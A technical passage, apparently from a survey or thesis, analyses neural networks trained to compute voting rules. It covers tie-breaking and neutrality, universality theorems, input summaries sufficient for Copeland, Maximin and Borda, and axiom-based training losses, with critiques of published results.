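Many programs that compute a voting rule's winner break ties by a fixed order, such as alphabetical order. A neutral network cannot reproduce these answers. Suppose A and B tie and the label is A. If the two candidates swap names, the label is still A, but a neutral network that chose A before must now choose B. This applies to every tie between two candidates, even if they are not interchangeable in the ballots.

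For Plurality with ten voters and three candidates, 17.3% of random profiles have a tie for the lead. If the labels break these ties alphabetically, a network that treats all candidates alike can match the label on at most half of the tied profiles, which limits its accuracy to 91.4%. The other 8.6% would look like failures to learn Plurality, although they result from the alphabetical tie-breaking.

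A symmetric network can still learn from such labels that two candidates are tied. For every profile in which the label favours one of them, there is an equally likely profile, with the candidates renamed, in which it favours the other. The network cannot predict which one the label will favour, so its loss is lowest when it gives each a probability of one half. An ordinary network can fit the labels by learning to prefer A, so it learns from the same examples to violate neutrality.

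Renaming the candidates at random doesn't remove this bias unless the renaming comes after the tie-breaking. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) describes a plain network that learns to elect committees, which are sets of several winners. The training procedure first renames the candidates in each profile at random, with the stated aim of treating them identically. It then finds the committee that violates the fewest axioms and breaks ties alphabetically. Because the tie-breaking comes after the renaming, the labels still favour names early in the alphabet, even though the profiles no longer favour any name.

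Anil and Bao removed tied elections from the data for most rules. This makes every label consistent with neutrality, but it also hides how a network handles ties. A network that always elected candidate 1 in a tie would lose no accuracy because the test contains no ties, even though ties would be common in use.

Li and colleagues do not state how they labelled ties, but their results rule out random tie-breaking. If all rankings are equally likely, more than a quarter of elections with 75 voters and 15 candidates have a tie for the most first-place votes. If they had labelled these ties at random, no network could have exceeded an accuracy of about 0.86 for Plurality, but theirs reached 0.99. They may have removed ties, accepted any of the tied winners, or used the same fixed order to break ties in the labels and in the network's output.

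### Sets of winners, lotteries and tie-breaking rules

The simplest remedy is to let the network output several winners, as the networks of Hornischer and Terzopoulou do. In the election with ten voters, a symmetric network of this type can elect both A and B, as Plurality does. It can fit every label, and a test of neutrality can include ties. But if only one person can hold the office, someone must still choose between A and B.

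A lottery makes that choice without favouring anyone. The network gives A and B the same probability, and a random draw decides. Both symmetries then hold for the candidates' chances, though not for the result of each draw. Officials should hold the draw only among tied candidates. If they drew from all the network's probabilities, a clear winner given 0.95 would lose one election in 20 to a candidate with less support. It is also safer to hold the draw in public, since a recount cannot reproduce it. Li and colleagues treat their network's output as a lottery and say that this avoids ties, but they also suggest electing the candidate with the highest probability. Ties can then occur again, because two candidates can share the highest probability.

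Software usually breaks such ties without reporting them. A standard function for finding the largest number in a list returns the first one if several are tied for largest, so the tied candidate listed first wins. If rounding makes one of two equal scores slightly larger, the candidate with that score wins regardless of order. A program that uses a symmetric network should therefore treat scores that differ by no more than the rounding error as equal and handle the tie with an explicit procedure.

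Xia discusses two common ways to break ties. One uses a fixed order of the candidates, which violates neutrality, and the other follows the ballot of one chosen voter, which violates anonymity. Both violate a symmetry more often than necessary. Xia proves that for every anonymous and neutral rule, some tie-breaking method preserves both symmetries on every profile where any method could. For complete rankings, Xia also gives an efficient algorithm for breaking ties this way.

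For Plurality with ten voters and three candidates, breaking ties by a fixed order violates neutrality on all 333 tied tallies, which make up 17.3% of random profiles. The best method violates it only on the 33 tallies where the tied candidates are interchangeable, which make up 2.5%. On those, it violates neutrality by electing A or B rather than elect C, whom everyone ranks last.

A symmetric network can name the set of winners, and a published procedure can then break any tie, first by using further information from the ballots and then, if a tie remains, by a draw. Feys proves that every reasonable tie-breaking procedure has one part that the data determine and one that is arbitrary. If the arbitrary part stays outside the network, voters can see when that part decides an election.

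## Which rules can a symmetric network not compute?

In theory, a large enough Deep Sets network can represent every anonymous voting rule. The theorems behind this assume that the network receives complete ballots and can add up enough numbers with enough precision. They don't show that training will find suitable weights. Some other symmetric networks cannot compute Copeland or Maximin, because of what they receive as input or how they guarantee neutrality.

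### What the universality theorems promise

A type of network is universal for a class of functions if networks of that type can approximate every function in the class as closely as we like. With a limited number of voters and candidates, there are finitely many profiles, so a close enough approximation of a voting rule gives the right winners on all of them.

In *Deep Sets* (2017), Zaheer and colleagues proved that if the possible elements are countable, any function of a set can be written as a decoder applied to a sum of codes, one for each element in the set. They number the possible elements and give element k the code 1/4ᵏ. No two sets then have the same sum, so a decoder can in principle look up the right output.

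A set contains each element only once, but several voters can submit the same ranking. Four ballots with ranking 2 would add up to 4/16, the same as one ballot with ranking 1, which has the code 1/4. The proof still works for elections if the codes shrink faster. With 21 voters, no ranking occurs more than 21 times, so if ranking k has the code 1/22ᵏ, the base-22 digits of the sum are the tally.

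Anil and Bao state that all three of their symmetric architectures are universal, assuming countably many possible ballots, a single number as output, and no ties. They rely on earlier proofs for Deep Sets and the Set Transformer, and give their own proof for the graph network, which treats ballots as connected points.

Their proof uses the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a procedure for telling graphs apart. The test colours each point according to its label, then repeatedly recolours every point according to its own colour and the colours of its neighbours. If two graphs end up with different numbers of points of some colour, they are different graphs. But different graphs can also end up with the same number of points of every colour. For example, every point in a hexagon or in a pair of separate triangles has two neighbours, so all the points keep the same colour and the test finds no difference.

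This problem can't arise in Anil and Bao's graphs, because every ballot is connected to every other. Two ballots get the same new colour only if they started with the same one, so the colours record how many voters submitted each ranking. The test therefore separates any two elections with different tallies. By an earlier theorem, a graph network that can separate all different graphs becomes universal with two more layers.

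### How long must the sum be?

For 77 voters and seven candidates, packing the tally into one number takes 5,040 digits in base 78, or about 9,500 decimal digits. The numbers in a typical neural network have about seven decimal digits of precision. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) argues that the guarantee for a single summed number cannot hold in practice.

One remedy is to require that the encoder and decoder be continuous, so that small changes in their input cause only small changes in their output. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) calls a function "continuously sum-decomposable" if it has the Deep Sets form with a continuous encoder and decoder. For M inputs between 0 and 1, M + 1 summed numbers are enough to represent every continuous function that does not depend on their order. The encoder can turn each input x into the list 1, x,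 x², …, xᴹ, because the sums of these powers determine the M inputs.

If we write each ranking as a number between 0 and 1, 22 sums are therefore enough for 21 voters, however many candidates there are. These sums need high precision because high powers of numbers below 1 are tiny. The tally needs very little precision but has an entry for every possible ranking. A useful network needs a summary with fewer entries than the tally and less precision than the sums. For most familiar rules, the pairwise or positional counts are enough.

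Anil and Bao's Deep Sets network had 1,065 units in each hidden layer, more than the 29 × 28 = 812 pairwise counts for 29 candidates. The comparisons are also easy to compute, since whether a voter prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their places in the voter's ranking. A network of this size could therefore very probably compute Copeland and Maximin almost exactly, but the trained network's accuracy was only 83% for Copeland and 78% for Maximin.

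The theorems are about which weights exist, but training still has to find them. A plain network is universal for an even larger class of functions, which includes all the anonymous rules, yet it did about as badly on Copeland.

### What the input allows

A network that receives a summary of the ballots instead of the ballots can only compute rules that the summary determines. *DeepVoting* (Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) states that a summary is sufficient for a rule if any two profiles with the same summary have the same winners under that rule.

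The social choice theorist Peter Fishburn classified voting rules by how much pairwise information they need. Rules in his class C1, such as Copeland, need only the winner of each two-way contest. Rules in C2, such as Maximin, also need the pairwise counts, and C3 contains all other rules. Plurality is very simple, but it belongs to C3 because pairwise counts do not determine how many voters rank each candidate first. The table adds positional counts, which Fishburn's classes leave out.

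| Summary | Numbers for seven candidates | Sufficient for | Not sufficient for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of each two-way contest | 21 | Copeland | Plurality, Borda, Maximin |
| Pairwise counts | 42 | Copeland, Maximin, Borda, Black, Kemeny | Plurality, single transferable vote |
| Positional counts | 49 | All scoring rules | Copeland, Maximin, Black, single transferable vote |
| Tally | 5,040 | All anonymous rules | – |

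A summary of the votes is insufficient to compute a voting rule if two profiles have the same summary but different winners. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. In another election, two voters rank A, B, C and one ranks C, B, A. In both elections, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 2 to 1. Under plurality, the first election is a three-way tie and A wins the second, so a network that receives only pairwise counts cannot compute plurality.

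Matone and colleagues list Black's rule in C2 but ask in their appendix whether pairwise counts are sufficient for it. They are sufficient, because they show whether there is a Condorcet winner, and if there isn't, adding up each candidate's votes in her two-way contests gives her Borda total.

Some rules need the whole tally, such as the rule that elects the top candidate of the most common complete ranking. The single transferable vote needs less than the whole tally when there are four or more candidates. It still needs more than pairwise or positional counts, because each elimination changes which candidates are first on the remaining ballots.

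A network that receives a summary containing only the results of the two-way contests cannot respond to anything else on the ballots. This guarantees that its output depends only on the information that Copeland uses, which is one of the three meanings of "the right reasons" for that rule. As with anonymity, the design ensures this, so it is no evidence of what the network has learned. An and Du make a similar point about inputs in general, writing that "the encoding implicitly imposes structure".

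### DeepVoting's results

Matone and colleagues trained plain networks on such summaries. The elections had 44 voters and 11 candidates, and all rankings were equally likely. Each network had about 100,000 weights, a hundredth as many as Anil and Bao's networks, and took as input one of three 11 × 11 tables or all three together. Every network was anonymous because the tables don't depend on the order of the voters, but none was designed to be neutral.

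They measured accuracy on profiles with a single winner. Bold figures mark the inputs that are sufficient for the rule.

| Rule | Two-way results | Pairwise counts | Positional counts | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | **1.000** | **0.087** | 0.552 | **1.000** |
| Maximin | 0.902 | **0.790** | 0.720 | **0.913** |
| Black | 0.866 | **0.088** | 0.767 | **0.880** |
| Borda | 0.826 | **0.934** | **0.086** | **0.844** |
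| Plurality | 0.355 | 0.289 | **0.999** | **0.997** |
| Single transferable vote | 0.446 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.106 |

The network's perfect score on Copeland is well above the 0.83 of Anil and Bao's best network, although Anil and Bao's elections had up to 29 candidates. But Matone and colleagues had already done the hard part of the rule, deciding who wins each two-way contest, and gave their network a table of the results. The table has a 1 for each contest a candidate wins, a ½ for each tie and a 0 for each loss, so her Copeland score is the sum of her row.

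When the network itself had to compare the pairwise counts with half the number of voters, its accuracy fell to 0.087. Picking one of 11 candidates at random would give 0.091.

More strangely, the network that received positional counts also did no better than chance on Borda, even though a Borda total is just a weighted sum of those counts. Neither the input nor the architecture can be the cause, because the same kind of network with the same input reached 0.767 for Black's rule, which uses the Borda total whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

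The Borda network probably failed because it had stopped responding to the ballots. The loss was the average difference, over the 11 candidates, between the network's probabilities and the correct ones. If there is one winner and the network gives her probability p, the loss is 2(1 − p)/11. A network with the same output for every election gives the winner a probability of 1/11 on average, so its loss is about 0.165, which matches the loss measured for Borda. Matone and colleagues also measured how much a voter could gain by abstaining. For this network the gain was zero, as it must be if the output never changes.

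Networks did not always do better with more information, either. The pairwise counts determine who wins each contest, so a network can compute anything from the counts that it can compute from the results. But for Maximin, networks were more accurate with the results (0.902) than with the counts (0.790), although only the counts are sufficient to determine the winner. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its input contains enough information to compute the rule.

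This weakens one of the conclusions in *DeepVoting*. Matone and colleagues note that none of their inputs is sufficient for the single transferable vote and that it was the hardest rule to learn. But the network given all three tables scored 0.106, while the network given only the two-way results scored 0.446. The three tables include the two-way results, so missing information cannot explain the lower score.

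A network that has sufficient input and high accuracy may still not compute the rule in the obvious way. The accuracy of the network that learned Borda from pairwise counts fell from 0.934 on random profiles to 0.611 on 6,945 profiles of real preferences. If the network had added up each candidate's counts and picked the largest total, switching to real preferences would not have changed its accuracy. The accuracy of the network that learned Copeland from two-way results fell only to 0.981.

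### When neutrality removes information

The network in *Objective Social Choice* also loses information, although it receives complete rankings. It sums each candidate's codes separately across voters. If the ballots contain only complete rankings, without records of the voters' experience, these sums contain no information beyond how many voters ranked each candidate in each position.

To see why, consider two ballots that both rank A third. Renaming the other candidates turns one ballot into the other and leaves A where she is. Because the encoder treats all candidates alike, A must get the same code on both ballots. The code can therefore depend only on her place. If cₖ is the code for place k, the sum for candidate x is

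n₁(x)c₁ + n₂(x)c₂ + … + nₘ(x)cₘ,

where nₖ(x) is the number of voters who rank x in place k. Extra layers before the addition don't help, since they only change the values of the codes. Extra layers afterwards receive only these sums.

*DeepVoting* gives an example of two elections in which each candidate has the same positional counts. In the first, three voters rank A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and D, A, B, C. In the second, they rank A, B, C, D; B, A, D, C; and D, C, B, A. In the first election, A beats B and there is no Condorcet winner. Copeland elects A and B, and Maximin elects A, B and D. In the second, B beats every rival by 2 to 1, so both rules elect her alone. Because the counts match, a network of this kind must give the same result in both elections, so it cannot compute either rule, whatever its size.

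Anil and Bao's Deep Sets network doesn't have this limit. Its encoder has separate weights for separate candidates, so its encoding of a ballot can record that the voter prefers A to B, but the network isn't guaranteed to be neutral.

### Is the election graph universal?

Li and colleagues represent an election as a graph of voters and candidates. Their network guarantees anonymity and neutrality, and they claim it is also "a universal approximator over the design space of voting mechanisms". By their Theorem 3.2, a graph network is universal on these graphs if it can distinguish all the graphs that the Weisfeiler–Leman test distinguishes. The theorem depends on a lemma that the test distinguishes any two different elections. Two elections count as the same if they differ only in the order of the voters and the names of the candidates.

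The labels make this harder than in Anil and Bao's case, where each point carries a complete ballot. In Li and colleagues' graphs, a point's label shows only whether it is a voter or a candidate, and the rankings are on the lines, so the test starts with no way to tell one candidate from another. For the proof, Li and colleagues replace each line with an extra point labelled with the line's value.

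The proof of the lemma assumes that two graphs have the same final colours and matches their points one by one, following the lines. When the matching reaches a voter and a candidate who both already have partners in the other graph, the proof relies on an unjustified claim that the line between those partners has the right colour. This claim can be false.

The following counterexample is our own and is small enough to check by hand.

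| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
| 2 | B, C, D, A, F, E, H, G |
| 3 | C, D, A, B, G, H, E, F |
| 4 | D, A, B, C, H, G, F, E |
| 5 | E, F, G, H, A, B, C, D |
| 6 | F, E, H, G, B, C, D, A |
| 7 | G, H, E, F, C, D, A, B |
| 8 | H, G, F, E, D, A, B, C |

Exactly one voter ranks each candidate in each place. In the first layer, each candidate therefore receives one message from the voter who ranks her first, one from the voter who ranks her second, and so on. All the voters start identical, so the eight candidates receive the same eight messages and remain identical. The voters remain identical too, because each has one candidate in each place. The same happens in every later layer, so the network gives each candidate a probability of 1/8, regardless of its weights or number of layers.

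A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 6 votes to 2, and every other pairing is a 4–4 tie. A, B, C and D therefore each have a worst result of 2 votes, while E, F, G and H each have 4, so maximin elects E, F, G and H. The network's failure to separate the two groups comes from message passing. Symmetry alone doesn't force a tie among all eight, because the candidates in one group are not interchangeable with those in the other.

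A second election is a direct counterexample to the lemma. Eight voters submit the eight rotations of A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, each starting with a different candidate. Each candidate again holds every place once, so the test gives the same colours as before. But each candidate now loses one contest by 7 to 1, so Maximin declares an eight-way tie, and no renaming turns one election into the other.

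### Why this doesn't explain the low accuracy for Copeland

Profiles in which every candidate holds every place once are extremely rare. With eight voters and eight candidates, about 1.1 × 10²⁰ of the roughly 7 × 10³⁶ possible profiles have this property. If all rankings are equally likely, that is about one profile in 64 quadrillion.

Message passing can fail in less regular profiles too, but only if at least two candidates have identical positional counts. If all the counts differ, they can identify the candidates, and three layers are enough. The first layer can give each candidate a state that records her counts, the second can let each voter record a whole ranking in terms of these states, and the third can pass the rankings back to the candidates. Li and colleagues' network has four layers. At the sizes they test, 75 voters with 15 candidates and 100 voters with 20 candidates, fewer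 than one random profile in a billion has two candidates with identical counts.

Their network was wrong about Copeland on 22% to 24% of the test elections, so nearly all of those errors must have another cause. The network wouldn't be wrong on the eight-voter election, because Li and colleagues' version of Copeland counts a tie as half a win. All eight candidates therefore score 3.5, so equal probabilities are correct.

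A more likely cause is that the route through the voters is hard to learn. The positional counts are available after one layer, but to compare A with B, the network has to create an identifier for each candidate and pass it through every voter. Two pieces of evidence fit this explanation. A version with a tenth of the weights was as accurate as the full network on Copeland and Maximin, which suggests that the network wasn't short of capacity. The network's accuracy on Maximin, 0.70 to 0.73, was also close to the 0.72 that Matone and colleagues' network reached from positional counts alone, though the elections differed in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

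### Possible repairs

Adding lines between the candidates would remove the problem in the eight-voter election. If the line from x to y carries the number of voters who prefer x to y, A's lines carry one 6, one 2 and five 4s, while E's carry seven 4s, so one layer is enough to distinguish them. The network stays anonymous because the counts do not depend on the order of the voters, and it stays neutral if all these lines share the same weights. It could then compute each candidate's Maximin score directly, by taking the smallest number on the lines from that candidate. It would still need the original lines to the voters, because pairwise counts are not enough to compute Plurality or the single transferable vote.

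The network in *Objective Social Choice* could instead compute a code for each pair of candidates on each ballot. Adding these codes up over the voters can give the number of voters who rank x in place i and y in place j, which is enough to work out the positional and pairwise counts. With 20 candidates, each ballot would need 380 codes rather than 20.

Averaging over all renamings of the candidates, as Hornischer and Terzopoulou did to make a network neutral, avoids the limit. An anonymous network that computes a neutral rule correctly gives the same winners under every renaming, so averaging doesn't change them. An averaged Deep Sets network can therefore represent every rule that is both anonymous and neutral, but it has to run m! times for each election. Giving the candidates random labels before a single run takes less computation. The labels let the network tell A from E, but the winner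 may depend on which labels are drawn unless the network has learned to ignore them for any other purpose.

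## Can the principles be taught through data or the training objective instead?

Researchers have tried to teach networks voting axioms by adding training examples and penalties in the loss function. Adding copies of profiles with the candidates renamed reduces the need for new data, but it makes a network no more neutral than adding new profiles does. Penalties can bring a network close to satisfying the Condorcet principle. But in Hornischer and Terzopoulou's experiments, networks without a built-in guarantee of anonymity or neutrality still violated these axioms on many profiles.

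### Training on renamed profiles

Rules such as Plurality are neutral, so researchers can make a new training example by renaming the candidates in an old one, without applying the rule again. Machine-learning researchers call this data augmentation. Xia proposed it for voting in 2013, but Hornischer and Terzopoulou knew of no test of it before their own.

They tested it in two ways. In the two-stage version, they trained a network on random profiles and copied it. They then continued training one network on the same profiles with the candidates renamed, and the other on equally many new profiles. In the mixed version, they fixed the share of new profiles in each training step and filled the rest with renamed copies of those new profiles. With a share of 10%, a step of 200 examples contained 20 new profiles and 180 copies. They ran similar tests with reordered voters instead of renamed candidates.

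In the mixed version, accuracy and neutrality were poor when fewer than 10% of the profiles were new. At shares of 10% or more, accuracy varied by at most five percentage points, though a loss of five points would double the errors of a network that starts at 95% accuracy. The plain and averaging networks lost little accuracy even at 10%. Over 5,000 steps, a 10% share reduces the number of new profiles from a million to 100,000, which would matter most for real elections, where data are scarce.

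Neutrality did not benefit in the same way. In some cases it hardly depended on the share of new profiles, and in the others, with negligible exceptions, it was highest with no copies. Similarly, in the two-stage version, the convolutional and averaging networks were almost always less neutral after training on renamed copies than after training on new profiles. The results for the plain network were mixed.

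### Why copies are no better than new profiles

Hornischer and Terzopoulou conclude that networks do not seem to learn principles from examples of this kind. But their comparison could hardly have shown an advantage for renamed copies. Under Impartial Culture, every renamed version of a profile is as likely as the original, and the copy has the label that the rule would give it, so a single renamed copy is statistically the same as a new example.

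The copies differ from new profiles only in that many come from the same few originals, so they are less varied. On average, they shift the weights in the same direction as new profiles would, but with at least as much random variation. We should therefore expect them to do no better than new profiles on either neutrality or accuracy. The experiment shows that copies are an easily produced substitute for new profiles, but it does not show how neutral a network would become with far more examples of either kind.

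Renaming the candidates can teach a network something new if the original data favour particular names. The committee experiments in *What Voting Rules Actually Do* include a distribution in which every voter submits the same ranking, with candidate 1 first, candidate 2 second and so on. Without renaming, a network could learn to elect the candidates with the lowest numbers and ignore the ballots. Real data could have a similar bias, for example if the incumbent were always candidate 1.

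Even then, the loss does not reward consistency between a profile and its renamed copy. Averaging the outputs over all renamings removes any inconsistency, and a short argument shows that it does so without raising the expected loss. The loss that Hornischer and Terzopoulou use for imitation is convex, which means that the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. The averaged network's loss on a profile is therefore at most the original network's average loss over all the renamed versions of that profile. If the distribution treats all candidates alike, the original network's expected loss is the same on renamed profiles as on the originals. Write f for the original network, f̄ for the averaged one, F for the rule, ℓ for the loss and E for the average over random profiles. Then

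E[ℓ(f̄(P), F(P))] ≤ E[ℓ(f(P), F(P))].

Averaging strictly lowers the loss if the original network's outputs for different names disagree. Accuracy could still fall in principle, because a lower loss does not always mean fewer wrong winners. But a designer who wants neutrality has no reason to expect the network to imitate a neutral rule less well. Training on renamed copies offers no such guarantee. Hornischer and Terzopoulou suggest that future work should draw on geometric deep learning, which studies how to build symmetries into networks.

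### Turning axioms into penalties

In their third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou wrote a loss function for each of several axioms and trained the networks to minimize the sum of these losses, instead of giving them a rule to imitate. Here p(x) is again the network's probability for candidate x, and D measures how far apart two sets of outputs are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two probability distributions are the same. The losses for a profile P are as follows.

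- *Anonymity*: reorder the voters at random N times and take the average of D between the outputs for P and for each reordered profile.
- *Condorcet*: if P has a Condorcet winner, take D between the network's output and the correct output, which has a 1 for her and 0 for everyone else. Otherwise the loss is zero.
- *Pareto*: for every pair of candidates a and b such that all voters rank a above b, add p(b).
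- *Independence*: pick N random pairs of candidates. For each pair, shuffle every ballot at random without changing the order of those two candidates, and add D between the outputs for the pair before and after.
- *No winner*: if no candidate has a probability of at least 0.5, add the amount by which the highest probability falls short.

They give no loss function for neutrality, although the same construction as for anonymity would work.

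These losses can be calculated for any profile and used to adjust the network's weights, but they do not measure violations directly. Suppose that reordering the voters changes the probabilities of A and B from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. The winner changes from A to B, which violates anonymity, but D is only about 0.0008. If the probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, A wins both times, but D is about 0.23, almost 300 times as large. Training on this loss therefore does the least to correct inconsistencies in near-ties, where a small one is enough to change the winner.

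A network can also make some of the losses zero without doing anything useful. If it gives every candidate a probability of 0.6 in every election, it elects everyone and has zero loss for anonymity, independence and the requirement of a winner. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained the averaging network only on independence and the requirement of a winner. The losses fell almost to zero, but the trained network did poorly on the axioms. The Condorcet and Pareto losses prevent this solution because they require some candidates to lose.

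### What the directly trained networks achieved

Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained the plain and convolutional networks on all five losses. For the averaging network, which is anonymous by design, they used only the Condorcet, Pareto and no-winner losses, because this combination worked best. The table gives the satisfaction rates under Impartial Culture, in percent. "Renamed" means they also averaged the network's outputs over all renamings of the candidates.

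| Network or rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Pareto | Independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 | 77.1 |
| Plain, renamed | 89.2 | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 42.2 | 85.3 |
| Convolutional | 85.2 | 67.2 | 92.0 | 100 | 39.5 | 76.8 |
| Convolutional, renamed | 92.2 | 100 | 94.5 | 100 | 40.0 | 85.4 |
| Averaging | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 100 | 41.8 | 81.7 |
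| Averaging, renamed | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 | 87.6 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Black | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 35.2 | 87.1 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |

The plain network failed the anonymity test on 22.2% of profiles, although its training included an anonymity loss that penalised this kind of inconsistency. The loss may still have helped. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested leaving out individual losses only for the averaging network, so we don't know how the plain network would have done without the anonymity loss.

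The best network, the averaging network with renaming, averages one point below Stable Voting, but this comparison depends on chance. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou repeated the tests five times and averaged the results, the network was slightly ahead under Impartial Culture (88.5 to 88.1) and the Euclidean model (88.6 to 87.8), and slightly behind under Mallows (87.3 to 87.6) and the urn model (86.8 to 87.8).

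The independence figures are inflated by elections with two candidates, which cannot fail the test because nothing on a ballot is left to shuffle once the order of the two is fixed. The test leaves out elections in which every candidate wins, including all those with a single candidate, and about a quarter of the remaining elections have two. Any rule therefore scores at least about 25%, even if it fails on every larger election. Copeland's 28.0% corresponds to passing only about 4% of elections with three or more candidates, compared with 24% for Stable Voting and 22% for the best network.

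### More training, less independence

Hornischer and Terzopoulou also continued to train an averaging network with renaming, adding 20,000 steps in each round. In the last round, they included the independence loss.

| Training | Condorcet | Independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 97.5 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| 20,000 more steps | 100 | 38.5 | 87.7 |
| 40,000 more steps | 100 | 34.8 | 87.0 |
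| 60,000 more steps, the last 20,000 with the independence loss | 100 | 31.8 | 86.3 |

The network's Condorcet rate rose to 100%, but its independence rate fell by 14 points. The fall in the last round alone could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of more than two points. Still, there is no sign that the independence loss term helped.

A likely cause of this decline is that nothing in the training encouraged the network to preserve independence until the last round. Even then, the loss required more than the axiom does. If x wins and y loses, independence requires only that y keep losing after the shuffle, whereas the loss penalises any change in either candidate's probability. The loss also measures the average change, while a profile fails the test if even one of at least several hundred variants makes a loser win. Arrow's theorem rules out full independence for a rule that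 is anonymous and Paretian, but it doesn't explain the decline, because Stable Voting satisfies the Condorcet principle on every profile and independence on 43.0%, and a network could in theory match it.

### Did the networks learn to vote with principles?

Hornischer and Terzopoulou conclude that networks "do learn to vote with principles" when they optimise the axioms directly, unlike networks that imitate a rule. The claim holds for only some of the principles.

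There is good evidence that the Condorcet principle can be taught this way. After longer training, the network showed no violations in a test on 400 profiles, although nothing in its architecture forced it to elect the Condorcet winner. The best network in the main experiment also elected the Condorcet winner more often than Borda does (96.8% against 93.8% in the five repeated tests). However, the Condorcet loss contains the correct winner for every profile that has a Condorcet winner. On these profiles, the network is in effect learning from labelled examples, much as Burka and colleagues' networks did when they trained on Condorcet winners, although Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe the task as unsupervised.

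The perfect Pareto scores are weaker evidence, since networks that only imitated a rule had perfect scores too.

The neutrality results contradict the claim. The averaging network satisfied neutrality on 72.5% of profiles before renaming. The same kind of network reached 80.5% when imitating Plurality, on elections with up to seven candidates instead of five. The rate rose to 100% only because Hornischer and Terzopoulou averaged the outputs over all renamings, which would make any anonymous network neutral, including the imitators they had judged unprincipled. They didn't average in the first experiment because it would have made the results harder to interpret. Part of the contrast between their two conclusions therefore comes from a step they applied to only one group of networks.

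The best network's two perfect scores for symmetry therefore come from its design. The other two architectures had to learn anonymity, and they failed the test for it on 22.2% and 14.8% of profiles.

The network's disagreements with known rules are not clear evidence of new principles either. Of the rules Hornischer and Terzopoulou compared it with, Black's rule was the closest, choosing the same winners on 91.0% of profiles. Black's rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and the network failed to do so on only 3.2% of those profiles. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from profiles without a Condorcet winner. On those, the objective required only that someone win and that no unanimously rejected candidate win, which leaves most choices open.

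In a more promising result for independence, Pu (2025), in *Voting Theory and Machine Learning*, reports that a transformer trained on the axioms found a new rule with a particularly high independence rate. A simple decision tree that Pu fitted to the single-winner version relied mainly on which candidates held the top places on the ballots. Pu takes this to explain the high rate, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because plurality counts only first places and its rate in Hornischer and Terzopoulou's tests was 28.5%, barely above the 25% that any rule gets from two-candidate elections.

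### Labels that violate the fewest axioms

Another approach puts the axioms into the labels. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, each label is the committee that violates the fewest of 13 axioms. The elections had 50 voters and five to seven candidates, and they covered every possible committee size. A plain network learned to predict these committees from the results of the two-way contests, the pairwise counts and the positional counts.

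The table shows the share of axiom checks that each method failed with seven candidates, averaged over 17 kinds of electorate. Borda here elects the candidates with the highest Borda totals.

| Method | All 13 axioms | Condorcet axiom for committees | The other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee with the fewest violations | 0.9% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Network | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% | 1.3% |
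| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 18.6% |

The network had the lowest overall violation rate of any practical method in the study, but its lead over Borda comes entirely from the Condorcet axiom. If there is a committee where a majority of voters prefers each member to each candidate outside it, this axiom requires choosing that committee. Borda did better on average on the other 12 axioms. The network violated the Condorcet axiom less often than the committees it was trained on. Some of those committees violated it because this allowed them to satisfy several other axioms, and the network apparently did not learn all of these exceptions.

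A second set of networks learned from only six of the 13 axioms. Any committee that satisfies these six also satisfies the other seven. These networks failed 6.9% of the checks for the six axioms, compared with 2.8% for the networks trained on all 13. The study attributes the difference to the additional information in the larger set. When no committee can satisfy all the axioms, the seven weaker ones still distinguish better committees from worse ones.

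Ties could also contribute. With fewer axioms, more committees are likely to tie for the fewest violations, and alphabetical order then determines which one becomes the label. Fairstein, Vilenchik and Gal (2024), in *Learning Aggregation Rules in Participatory Budgeting*, had a similar problem with networks that choose which public projects to fund. Training on correct outcomes could fail when many outcomes tied for best, so they also added each outcome's score directly to the loss. This rewards the network for any of the best outcomes, not just the one in the label.

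Labels can only express axioms that can be checked on a single profile. Given one profile and one committee, a program can check whether the committee respects a majority, but not whether the method treats all candidates alike (neutrality). *What Voting Rules Actually Do* therefore uses only axioms that can be checked this way and doesn't test its networks for neutrality. The networks' low violation rates also depend on the electorate. On real preferences, networks trained on a mixture of artificial preferences failed 10.2% of the checks, compared with 30.3% for random committees.

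The study also searched for better scoring rules because Borda had done so well. A short search found point values for each place in a voter's ranking that led to slightly fewer violations than Borda's. A scoring rule cannot satisfy every axiom on the list, but anyone can see how many points it gives each place.

### Penalties for perverse effects of voting

Some axioms concern how the result changes when one voter behaves differently. Participation, for example, requires that no voter get a result she prefers by staying home. To teach it, Matone and colleagues took networks that already imitated known rules and trained them further with a penalty meant to capture the most any voter could gain by abstaining. Calculating this penalty for 44 voters requires running the network on 44 additional elections, each with one voter removed.

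This training reduced the average penalty for the network that imitated Copeland from 0.222 to 0.0000 on 1,056 new profiles, and moved only about 3% of the network's winning probability to different candidates. The other networks also reached 0.0000, though the one that imitated the single transferable vote had started there because it was hardly better than guessing. The Plurality network moved about 16% of its probability, even though Plurality never gives a voter a reason to stay at home.

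A penalty of zero on these profiles doesn't prove that the new rules satisfy participation. Matone and colleagues cite a theorem that no rule with a single winner can satisfy both participation and the Condorcet principle if there are at least four candidates and 12 voters. The profiles had 11 candidates and 44 voters, so the theorem applies. If the adjusted Copeland network always elects the Condorcet winner, its choice of winner must violate participation on some profiles. Matone and colleagues note that the paradox arises in only about 4% of profiles, so the violations may be hard to find.

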